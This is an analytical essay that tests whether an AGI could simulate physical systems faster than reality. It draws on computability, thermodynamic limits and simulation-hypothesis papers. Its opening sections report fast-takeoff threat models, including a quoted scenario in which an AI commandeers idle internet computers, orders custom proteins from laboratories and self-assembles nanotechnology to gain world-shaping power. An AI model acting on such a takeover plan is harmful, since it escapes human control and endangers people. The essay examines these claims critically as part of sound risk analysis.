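# Could an AGI simulate the world faster than it happens? Feasibility, requirements and what follows for fast takeoff

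## The claim, where it comes from and what it assumes

Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) think a sufficiently capable AI system could simulate the real world accurately and faster than events happen. If so, it could skip much of the trial and error that slows human science and engineering. It could test a drug, a machine or a political strategy thousands of times in simulation before anyone tried it in reality. The claim is part of a larger dispute about how quickly AI could go from matching people to far exceeding them.

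An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can. According to *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the leading AI companies' stated goal is to build AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the rise from AGI to superintelligence, and a fast takeoff is one that takes minutes, days or a few weeks.

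The idea that the rise could be so quick goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1966 he reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* spells out what Good left implicit, that the process can repeat. One AI system creates a second, which creates a third, each better at AI research than the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

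*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) collects the best-known estimates of how long a fast takeoff would last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 of "minutes, hours, or days". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2008 that self-improvement, once past a critical point, reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less".

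Yudkowsky's argument did not depend entirely on that speed, though. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprints a 2008 exchange in which the economist Robin Hanson described Yudkowsky's view as growth from insignificance to world-conquering strength "within roughly a week". Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of development before the critical point, and that a rise lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". He counted time in processor steps. A chip running at two billion cycles a second completes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁷ in two years, so both periods are long on that scale. The difference matters for simulation because a method that cut ten years of research to one would be far too slow for a week-long takeoff but fast enough for a two-year one.

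These arguments concern the speed of thought, but new technology also needs tests. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, traces much of AI's expected power to advances in science and technology. Another page there, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, concedes that minds that think a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It uses the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to twelve minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and twelve minutes. Simulation is a proposed way to shorten the time spent on tests, which corresponds to the hour in the shop.

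Some participants in the debate think the main question is how good the simulations would be. An AGI that could simulate physical systems perfectly would not need laboratories. If its simulations fell below some high threshold of quality, it would need people or robots to run experiments, which can go only as fast as matter and living things respond. Those who expect simulation to succeed point out that physicists already know the laws that govern anything an AGI would want to build. In their view, people run experiments because their simulation programs are crude and their computers too small, and a future AGI with a giant computing cluster could fix both problems.

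### How proponents have put it

A well-known early version comes from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and is quoted in Kevin Kelly's essay *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). In the scenario, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's idle computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, working out the three-dimensional shape that a given chain of amino acids will take. It emails rush orders for such chains to a dozen laboratories, and a courier delivers the products two days later. When mixed, they "self-assemble into an acoustically controlled nanodevice", a molecular machine controlled by sound that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly objects that thinking alone cannot solve such problems.

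The passage's timetable depends on simulation, although the word does not appear. The schedule has room for only one delivery, so before the first order goes out the AI must know how proteins that nobody has ever made will fold, how they will fit together and how the finished device will behave. Every failed batch would add at least two days, and deliveries alone would take more than six months in a project that needed a hundred successive rounds. The LessWrong entry *intelligence explosion* briefly describes the same route, in which an AI applies its cognitive power to protein folding and then builds nanocomputers.

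Isaac King, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, made a more general argument. The journalist Timothy Lee had written there that chess misleads people about AI because, unlike most real problems, it has fixed rules and players can see the whole board, so a computer can look many moves ahead. King replied that the real world also "follows a set of relatively simple deterministic rules", the rules of physics. Lee quotes this reply in the newsletter article *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* and answers that an accurate simulator first requires a great deal of real-world data.

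In his full comment on Understanding AI, King grants that reality offers vastly more possible moves than chess, where a player has about 35 options at each turn. But chess already has too many sequences of moves for a computer to search them all, so programs discard unpromising lines and judge positions by rules of thumb. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, acquired such judgement by playing against itself, for nine hours by King's account, while its neural network learned from the results. He argues that hidden information doesn't make the problem different in kind either, because a planner can assign probabilities to what an opponent may do and choose the move with the best expected result. On Lee's reading, an AI would practise inside a simulated physical world as AlphaZero practised on a simulated board.

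King also applies the argument to people. He imagines training a huge AI model on the output of scientific instruments such as the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that produces more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data a day. He concludes that an AI able to predict physics could predict human behaviour "as a side effect, since humans run on physics".

Another commenter called that an overstretch, and the reply narrows the claim. Its writer accepts that a program with the laws of physics written into it could not feasibly simulate a human, or even a single molecule. The writer instead proposes a neural network that learns from physics data to predict the outcomes of many different experiments, much as AlphaZero learned to judge positions without calculating every line of play.

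Defenders of simulation in the same thread describe physical testing as "just a handy shortcut" for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything. They cite skyscrapers, which engineers get right the first time without building prototypes to see whether they fall. They also make the milder claim that a superintelligence could run some physical tests and still outmanoeuvre people, provided it needed few tests and could run them quickly enough.

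### What a simulation involves

A simulation is a calculation that imitates how a real system changes over time. For example, to simulate a ball thrown across a field, a program can store four numbers, which are the ball's height, its distance from the thrower, and its speed in each of those two directions. The program uses the laws of motion to calculate the four numbers a thousandth of a second later, then repeats the calculation from the new numbers. A three-second flight takes 3,000 of these steps. If each step needs 20 arithmetic operations, the whole flight needs 60,000.

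Computer scientists call one such operation a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and they measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A laptop running at ten billion FLOP/s would simulate the flight in six millionths of a second. The speed-up factor is the time that passes inside the simulation divided by the time the computer takes to run it. For the ball, that is three seconds divided by six millionths of a second, or 500,000. A factor above 1 means the simulation runs faster than real time.

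The simulation's initial conditions are the real ball's measured position, speed and launch angle at the moment of release. The program also needs parameters such as the ball's weight and the drag of the air. Fidelity is how closely the outputs one cares about match what happens, which here means how close the calculated landing point is to the real one. An error of one degree in the launch angle lowers the fidelity, and so does leaving out a gust of wind. Tracking every molecule of air would capture the gust, but it would require so many more operations that the speed-up would be lost.

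A learned simulator is a neural network trained on examples, either many filmed throws or many runs of the slower program. It can predict the landing point from the throw without computing the steps between. With either kind of simulator, someone with a hundred computers can also simulate a hundred throws at once and keep the best.

### Three versions of the claim

Proponents make claims of very different strength. In the strong version, an AGI could run an accurate copy of the whole world, including people, faster than real time. The idea resembles Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that computes the entire future from complete knowledge of the present. King's remark that humans run on physics suggests this version, but he writes about predicting behaviour and does not say that an AI could copy the whole world.

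The middle version claims that an AGI could simulate particular systems, such as a drug, a machine or a market, well enough to skip most real tests. The protein scenario and the skyscraper example belong here. This claim can hold for bridges and fail for medicines, so it has to be assessed separately for each kind of system. The research organisation Epoch AI similarly recommends, in *the missing half of ai futurism debates*, that forecasters estimate how long particular technologies would take to develop, as well as how far AGI would raise economic growth.

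The weak version is that an AGI could model the world well enough to plan better than its human rivals. Its model could be wrong in many places as long as theirs was worse. The milder claim in the comment thread is close to this. So is one of Yudkowsky's statements in the debate with Hanson, that a well-designed mind would do more while using less sensory data than a human, though it "does not use zero data".

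### The seven premises

The most ambitious use of the claim is to argue that simulation would let AI capability grow at the speed of computers instead of laboratory experiments. This argument depends on seven premises.

1. A computer can calculate how the system behaves from known laws.
2. The computation outruns the system, at the level of detail that the question demands.
3. Many runs can go side by side, so that an AGI can compare thousands of designs or plans in the time of one.
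4. The AGI can obtain the starting state and the parameters with enough precision.
5. Errors stay small for as long as the forecast has to hold.
6. The simulation covers people, singly and in groups, wherever their choices affect the outcome.
7. The results can stand in for experiments, so that real time stops limiting the growth of capability.

The thrown ball satisfies the first five premises, and nobody's choices matter once it is in the air. The sixth premise becomes relevant if a fielder underneath might run for the catch.

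The three versions draw on these premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Strong version | Middle version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Known laws suffice | For everything | For the system in question | Roughly |
| 2. Faster than real time | For the whole world | Usually, though parallel runs can make up for slow ones | Fast enough to inform a decision |
| 3. Many runs at once | Only for comparing plans | For searching among designs | Useful but not required |
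| 4. Starting state and parameters | For the whole world | For the system in question | Better than the rivals' information |
| 5. Small errors | For as long as the copy runs | For as long as the test it replaces | Smaller than the rivals' errors |
| 6. People | All of them | Only where they are part of the system, as in a market | Those whose conduct the plan depends on |
| 7. Stands in for experiments | Follows from the others | For most tests | Not required |

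The strong version implies the seventh premise, because an accurate copy of the world would contain accurate copies of its laboratories. For the middle version, the premise must be established separately for each kind of test. The middle version also doesn't require each simulation to run faster than the real system. A thousand slower simulations running in parallel can still save time if they replace a thousand tests that engineers would otherwise carry out one after another. The weak version includes no claim about experiments. An AGI that only planned better than people would still have to wait for results wherever progress depended on a test.

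Luuk splits the argument about fast takeoff into a chain of conditions, starting with a superintelligence that already exists. To gain world-shaping power quickly, the system must either have the necessary knowledge from the start or acquire it within minutes to a couple of weeks, and then turn that knowledge into control over events at a similar pace. The seventh premise, on simulation, concerns how the system acquires knowledge. If people would need months of laboratory work to learn what is missing, accurate simulation is one way the system could learn it within two weeks.

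The same need arises earlier, during the rise from AGI to superintelligence, because each round of AI improving AI has to wait for the tests it requires. The answer may differ between the two stages, since new software can be tested on the computer where it will run, while a new protein or chip has to exist before anyone can measure it.

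## When a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates

A simulation can run faster than a real system because its computer takes steps faster than the system changes, or because its program leaves out detail that doesn't affect the answer. The simulation of the thrown ball had both advantages, since it ran on a fast chip and tracked four numbers instead of trillions of trillions of atoms.

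Some simulations run slower than real time even on fast hardware. Programs that track individual atoms usually advance by about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per step because atoms vibrate so quickly, and at that rate one simulated second takes 10¹⁵ steps. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would need nearly six days to simulate that second, even if it completed a whole step in every cycle. Simulating such a system faster than real time requires leaving the atoms out, which works only if the system's behavior can be predicted without tracking them.

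### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to working out its outcome. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) summarises his principle that most non-trivial systems take roughly as many steps to simulate as they take to run. If he is right, only a faster computer can get ahead of them.

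Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells that all update at once, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the previous step. Suppose the row starts with a single black cell. At each step, every black cell in effect sends one copy of itself one place left and another one place right, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel. A cell is therefore black if an odd number of routes lead to it from the start. After n steps, a route that ends k places to the right of the start must include r = (n + k)/2 moves to the right. The number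 of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(n, r), which counts the ways to choose r moves out of n, so the cell is black only if C(n, r) is odd. (If n + k is odd, no route reaches the cell and it is white.) After four steps the coefficients are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so only the two outermost cells are black.

The formula gives a cell's colour much faster than running the automaton does. C(n, r) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary position where r has a 1. One million is 11110100001001000000 in binary, so comparing 20 pairs of digits gives the colour of any cell after a million steps. Running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates. The same test shows that the row contains only 128 black cells, since one million has seven 1s in binary and 2⁷ = 128.

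Rule 30 looks just as simple. A cell copies its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. From one black cell, the centre column begins black, black, white, black, black and continues with no visible pattern. Running the rule to find the nth cell of that column takes about n² updates. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* offers a prize for determining whether finding the nth cell requires effort at least proportional to n.

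The diagonals near the pattern's right edge are regular, each repeating with its own period. But *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) reports no obvious way to calculate the period of the nth diagonal in less than exponential time. Its list of periods came from running the rule for 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) steps.

None of this proves that Rule 30 has no shortcut. Zenil and colleagues note that Wolfram does not seem to settle whether shortcuts don't exist or just haven't been found. People's past failure to find one is now weaker evidence that none exists, because mathematicians using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

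### An exact definition

Wolfram informally defines a process as irreducible if the only way to reach its nth state is to pass through all the earlier ones. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) shows that this definition is too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last one. The process would then not count as irreducible, because the program never passes through the true earlier states, even though it saves no work.

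Their own definition allows for such programs. Let T(n) be the time that the most efficient step-by-step program takes to reach state n. Another program counts as an approximation of that one if it meets two conditions:

- On its way to state n, it writes down a record for each earlier state, in order.
- A fixed decoding program can turn record i into state i in a time that becomes negligible, as i grows, beside T(i)/i, the average cost of one step.

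A process is computationally irreducible if every program that computes state n, for all n, is an approximation in this sense. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program for such a process can run faster than the step-by-step one by more than a constant factor.

A simulation of an irreducible process can still be faster than the process by a constant factor. By a standard theorem, any Turing machine (the usual mathematical model of a computer) can be redesigned to run in any chosen fraction of its original time, plus the time it takes to read the input. The redesigned machine handles many symbols in each step, much as better hardware would. An AGI could therefore simulate an irreducible process ten or a thousand times faster than it happens. But the speedup could not keep growing as the AGI looked further ahead, as it does with the formula for Rule 90.

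Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether any particular process meets their definition. Rule 30, the factorials and the prime numbers are only candidates. Wolfram's principle is therefore still a conjecture even for simple automata, and applying it to drugs or economies extends it further.

A process may also have shortcuts from only some starting states. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, by the computer scientist John Regehr, gives the example of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable pattern. But a program called Hashlife can skip many of its steps. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so a square of 16 by 16 cells determines the state of its central 8 by 8 cells four steps later. Hashlife stores that result and reuses it wherever the same square appears again, then does the same with larger squares and longer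 jumps. On patterns with enough repetition, the number of steps it simulates grows exponentially with running time.

### Predicting less than everything

Irreducibility concerns the exact state of a system, but most practical questions, such as whether a bridge will stand, require less detail. Coarse-graining replaces fine detail with averages or summary variables so that a model takes less computation to run. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether coarse-graining could make complicated automata predictable.

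They grouped cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that would keep the coarse picture correct. Running the original automaton and then coarse-graining the result had to give the same picture as coarse-graining the starting row and then running the new rule. They required an exact match for every possible starting row and found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

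Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. Every three steps, these blocks update by Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. An isolated black region 100 blocks wide therefore loses one block at each end per update, and dividing its width by two shows that it vanishes after 50 updates, or 150 steps of Rule 146.

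But nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Among the 256 rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld count only Rule 110 as proven. It can carry out any computation, and they call it irreducible because no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Zwirn and Delahaye use a stricter standard and list Rule 110 as another unproven candidate. The coarse version of Rule 110 is nearly useless because it tracks a five-cell pattern that the rule never produces, so after the first step it always correctly forecasts that the pattern is absent.

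*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld's follow-up, gives a better example, a 14-colour automaton that can also carry out any computation. Its designers had left part of its rule unspecified, so Israeli and Goldenfeld made cells keep their current colour in those cases. The completed automaton has a four-colour coarse version in which nothing ever changes. This version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and omits everything more complicated.

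Rule 30 was among the 16 automata for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse version. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) used a faster search to check every way of reducing one elementary automaton to another with blocks of up to seven cells. It found 56 new reductions, but none for those 16. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that larger blocks would work, since their numerical experiments suggest that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. But those versions can be as uninformative as Rule 110's.

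These results show that forecasting a system can be possible even when no shortcut exists for computing its details, so the simplest argument from irreducibility fails. The same is true of gases in physics. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Engineers still predict the air's temperature and pressure without tracking any molecule.

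But the results do not show that every useful question can be answered with little computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that the system determines which coarse descriptions work, and the observer can choose only among those. From the blocks of Rule 146, one can predict when a large black region will vanish, but not the colour of a particular cell inside a mixed block. A proponent of the middle version therefore has to show, for each kind of system, that a working coarse description captures the outcome people care about. For a medicine, that outcome might be a rare side effect that depends on molecular detail.

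### Quantum systems

Molecules and materials obey quantum mechanics, but even a quantum computer has no general shortcut for simulating them. Dominic Berry, Graeme Ahokas, Richard Cleve and Barry Sanders showed this in 2007 with the no-fast-forwarding theorem. It covers quantum algorithms that learn about a system by looking up entries of its Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that describes the system's energy and determines how the system changes. No such algorithm can simulate every system in a broad class for a time t with a number of look-ups that grows more slowly than t.

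The proof uses a system that performs a calculation as it evolves. After a time proportional to N, its state reveals whether a list of N binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. Earlier work had shown that a quantum computer must look up at least half the digits to determine this. A simulation that could reach the final state with far fewer look-ups would break that limit.

Some systems can still have shortcuts. A single quantum spin in a steady magnetic field turns at a constant rate, so a formula gives its direction at any later time. Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov found larger families of such systems in 2017. They also showed that if every system in a certain simple class had an exponential shortcut, quantum computers could efficiently solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Most complexity theorists think quantum computers can't do this,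 but nobody has proved it.

The theorem limits how the number of operations grows with the length of the simulated period, but not how fast a computer can perform them. Suppose a simulation needs c operations for each simulated second and the computer performs s operations a second. Simulating t seconds then takes ct/s seconds, so the speed-up factor is s/c however long the period is. If c is a billion and s is a trillion, the simulation runs a thousand times faster than reality. In practice, energy and hardware limit s.

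### Many runs at once

Simulations slower than reality can still save time if they run in parallel, but not if each has to wait for the previous one's result. Suppose a wear test on an engine part lasts 30 days and an accurate simulation of it takes 60. With a thousand computers, an AGI could compare a thousand designs in 60 days, while a workshop with one test bench would need 82 years. But if each design depended on the previous test's result, ten rounds would take 600 days in simulation and 300 on the bench.

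To speed up a single run, programmers divide its work among many processors. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part they cannot divide limits the gain. If a fraction p of the work can be divided among N processors, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 95 per cent of a simulation's work can be split among processors, a thousand processors will run it about 19.6 times faster than one. Even an unlimited number could not make it more than 20 times faster, because the remaining 5 per cent would take as long as before.

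A physical simulation is usually easier to split up by space than by time. With one processor for each cell, Rule 30 needs a million rounds to complete a million steps, instead of a trillion updates. But each round needs the results of the previous one, so extra processors cannot simply start on later rounds. Regehr describes the same difficulty for simulations on a grid. Processors that handle neighbouring regions must exchange results at the boundary, so none can get far ahead of the others. The Time Warp method lets a processor run ahead on a guess and go back if a late message shows that the guess was wrong. This can reduce waiting, but it helps little when the guesses are often wrong.

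Complexity theorists call problems that seem to resist division in this way P-complete. A problem is P-complete if an ordinary computer can solve it in reasonable time and a drastically faster parallel method for it would give one for every other problem that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. "Drastically faster" means that the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, with a feasible number of processors. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Most theorists believe that no such method exists for P-complete problems, though this too is unproven. P-completeness does not rule out smaller speedups.

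### Whether computers can calculate physics at all

Nobody has proved that computers can approximate every physical process, but physicists know of no experiment that reveals a process they can't approximate. Computers must round off continuous quantities, though programmers can usually reduce the error by taking smaller steps, which requires more computation. Quantum mechanics also limits prediction, because it generally gives only the probabilities of a measurement's results. A perfect simulation of a radioactive atom could give the chance that the atom decays in the next minute, but not the moment it will decay.

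Some questions about a physical system can't be answered by any general method, even when its laws are exact and deterministic. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving under suitably arranged forces could act as a universal computer, with the digits of its position serving as memory. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every starting position, whether Moore's particle will ever enter a given region.

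Undecidability is a weak objection to the claim about AGI. Moore's particle needs unlimited precision in its position, and in a real system random disturbances would scramble the later digits. The undecidable questions also concern whether something will ever happen. An engineer who asks whether a part will fail within ten years can simulate those ten years and check.

### A simulator inside its own world

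An AGI that simulated the whole world would also have to simulate itself. In papers published in 2001 and 2008, the physicist David Wolpert proved that no computer can correctly predict everything about a universe that contains it. His proof treats a computer as any device that someone can set up with a question and that later answers yes or no. The device can predict a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about that quantity, some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer.

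Suppose a lamp is connected to the device so that it lights if the device answers no and stays dark if the device answers yes. If the device is asked whether the lamp will light, its answer will be wrong however it is set up, because answering yes keeps the lamp dark and answering no lights it. The argument doesn't depend on the device's speed or memory, so it applies even to an infinitely fast computer with perfect data.

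Wolpert also proved that two independent devices cannot both predict each other. Suppose device A must say whether B will answer yes, while B must say whether A will answer no. For both to be right, A's answer would have to match B's and B's would have to be the opposite of A's, which is impossible. So two rival AGIs could not both predict each other perfectly.

In *The Slowdown Theorem*, the mathematician Jonathan Gorard applies similar reasoning to speed. He imagines a machine that runs a shortcut program to predict its own final state and is programmed to end in a different one. The contradiction means that no shortcut program can work for every machine of this kind, so at least one must be irreducible. Gorard concludes that no simulation could run ahead of a computable universe that allows such machines. His theorem does not show that proteins or bridges are irreducible, since neither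 computes a forecast of itself and then does something different.

Wolpert's result refutes the strong version of the claim, taken literally, because an accurate copy of the whole world would have to include the AGI and everything its answers affect. An AGI could avoid the contradiction by leaving itself out of the simulation. Its forecast would be reliable only for events that its actions did not change, and people who learn of a forecast can make it wrong, much as the lamp does.

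The middle and weak versions remain possible. When a computer simulates a bridge under test, its answer does not affect the bridge. An AGI choosing between two plans can simulate the consequences of each without first predicting which it will choose.

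## How much computation the world would take at each level of detail

A simulation runs faster than reality if the computer can do the operations for each simulated second in less than a second. The number of operations depends on the level of detail, and physics limits how fast the computer can do them.

### Heat

Computers give off heat, and for ordinary designs physics sets a minimum. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least

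k_B T ln 2

of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. The memory has fewer possible states than before, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as it lost. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives the minimum at room temperature as about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It also reviews objections, including the argument that engineers could in principle carry out even an erasure in a thermodynamically reversible way.

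Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested Landauer's limit with a one-bit memory made from a single microscopic particle. The particle sat in a trap with two wells, one representing 0 and the other 1. They erased the bit by forcing the particle into a chosen well, and measured the heat released. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat levelled off at Landauer's limit.

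Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), one arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules). If such an operation erases a thousand bits, which is only a round guess, Landauer's minimum for it is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so chips could become about 50,000 times more efficient before reaching it. Reading from main memory takes about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching a 16-bit number uses over 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Physical simulations fetch numbers constantly because every step needs the results of the last.

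A data centre that used one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, for 16-bit arithmetic alone would reach about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At Landauer's minimum, the same power would provide about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s.

A computer that erased nothing could escape the limit. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely with reversible operations, meaning operations whose inputs can be recovered from their outputs (Lloyd 1999, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*). Such a computer would use energy for each operation and recover it afterwards. But it would still have to correct its errors, and correction erases information because it turns several faulty states into one correct state. Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off less heat than conventional ones, but nobody has built a large reversible computer.

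### Speed

Quantum mechanics limits speed even for a computer that gives off no heat. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least

h / 4E

to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. Here h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinct from the original only when the parts have moved far enough out of step, and with little energy they do so slowly. A system that goes through a long series of distinct states needs twice as long for each, so one joule buys at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

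Lloyd applied the limit to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop, which by E = mc² contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Using the faster rate, for a switch back and forth between two states, he obtained 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, nearly 10²⁹ times the speed of the gigawatt data centre.

No one could build such a laptop from ordinary materials. Nearly all the energy in a kilogram of matter is in the mass of its particles, where it can't be used to flip bits. Releasing it would turn the laptop into something that Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* compares to a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. Conventional computers also use billions of electrons to store one bit, partly for reliability.

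Sandberg gives a stricter limit for ordinary matter. Above about 10¹⁵ changes of state a second, the energy involved exceeds that of chemical bonds, and the material starts to break up. Current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly. A kilogram of carbon has 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if every atom switched at the maximum rate, the block would make 5 × 10⁴⁰ changes a second. If each change erased one bit, the block would give off more than 10²⁰ watts, several hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Heat would therefore limit the computer's speed long before the strength of chemical bonds did.

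### Why a full copy needs so much matter

The physical limits on computers also apply to the systems they simulate. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2001), Lloyd calculated that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. A computer made from the entire universe could have done no more, and a quantum computer would need at least that many operations and bits to simulate the universe's whole history accurately, because it must reproduce every change that took place. A computer made from half the universe therefore couldn't accurately simulate the whole universe as fast as it happens.

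For a smaller system the comparison is less strict, since a computer might put more of its energy to use than a cold rock does. Memory is then the harder problem. Sandberg expects that molecular memory could hold about one bit per atom. The atmosphere contains roughly 10⁴⁴ molecules. Recording each one's position and velocity takes six numbers, or 192 bits if each number has 32 bits, so the full record needs about 2 × 10⁴⁶ atoms of memory. If they were carbon atoms, the memory would weigh about 75 times as much as the atmosphere, even though this record omits the molecules' rotation, their vibration and all quantum effects.

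In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Vazza (2025) calculated the energy needed to simulate far more than the air. The simulation hypothesis is the idea that people live inside a computer simulation, and he wanted to know whether a universe like this one could run one. He started with a limit from black hole physics on how much information a region can contain, given its size and energy. He then multiplied that number of bits by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space.

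He found 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits for the visible universe, and encoding them would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times as much energy as the universe contains. Encoding Earth alone would take about 10⁷⁵ bits and 3 × 10⁵² joules, roughly the energy from converting a cluster of several hundred thousand stars entirely into energy. The computer would need about that much energy again for every step.

Vazza also considered a coarser Earth. The IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects neutrinos, particles that can pass through the whole planet, and the most energetic have a wavelength of about 10⁻²¹ centimetres. He reasoned that a simulation with less detail than that would contradict what IceCube observes. This version needs only 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits, and the Sun radiates enough energy to encode them in about two minutes. But each step can cover only 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even on a black hole used as a computer,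 one simulated second would take between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 1.3 million to 100 million years. (Vazza gives the shorter time as 14 million years, which does not match his figure in seconds.)

Vazza's coarse version is still wasteful because it gives every part of Earth, at every moment, the resolution needed only for a rare neutrino. Updating all of its bits at every step would take about 4 × 10⁸² operations for each simulated second. By Lloyd's formula, that is over ten million times more than the entire mass of Earth can perform in a second, which is about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations.

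Critics object more generally to Vazza's demand for detail. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an article that accompanied a commentary by Edge and Brown (2026), points out that Nick Bostrom's original argument never required a complete physical copy. Bostrom proposed leaving out the microscopic structure of Earth's interior and filling in fine detail only when someone looks. Cannon (2025), in *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation*, agrees that a simulation could store compressed statistical descriptions and add detail on demand. He also thinks reversible computing might let error correction use much less energy than Vazza assumes.

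These replies are good answers to Vazza's argument about whether people live in a simulation, but they help an AGI less. Bostrom's simulation only has to convince the people inside it, so when one of them looks through a microscope, the program can invent any picture that looks right. An AGI that wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver needs the picture a real microscope would show. It can save computation only by leaving out detail that doesn't affect the answer.

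Leaving out detail can still greatly reduce the information a simulation needs. Vazza, citing his earlier work, says that about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits are enough to describe statistically how galaxies came to form a web on the largest scales, compared with 10¹²⁴ bits for the full universe. He doubts, though, that an error-free simulation of every scale could be compressed nearly that far.

### The atmosphere

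Weather models divide the air into boxes and calculate the average wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each. If the boxes are 10 kilometres wide and stacked in 100 layers, covering the Earth takes about five million columns, or 500 million boxes. If each box needs 10,000 operations per step and a step covers one minute, the model needs roughly 10¹¹ operations per simulated second. A computer performing 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s would simulate the weather 10,000 times faster than it happens and finish a ten-day forecast in under two minutes.

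Making the boxes ten times narrower requires a thousand times as much computation. There are ten times as many boxes from east to west and ten times as many from north to south, and the time steps must be ten times shorter. Air and pressure waves cross a narrower box sooner, and the simulation would become inaccurate or unstable if they skipped whole boxes in one step. One-kilometre boxes thus require about 10¹⁴ operations per simulated second, and 100-metre boxes about 10¹⁷.

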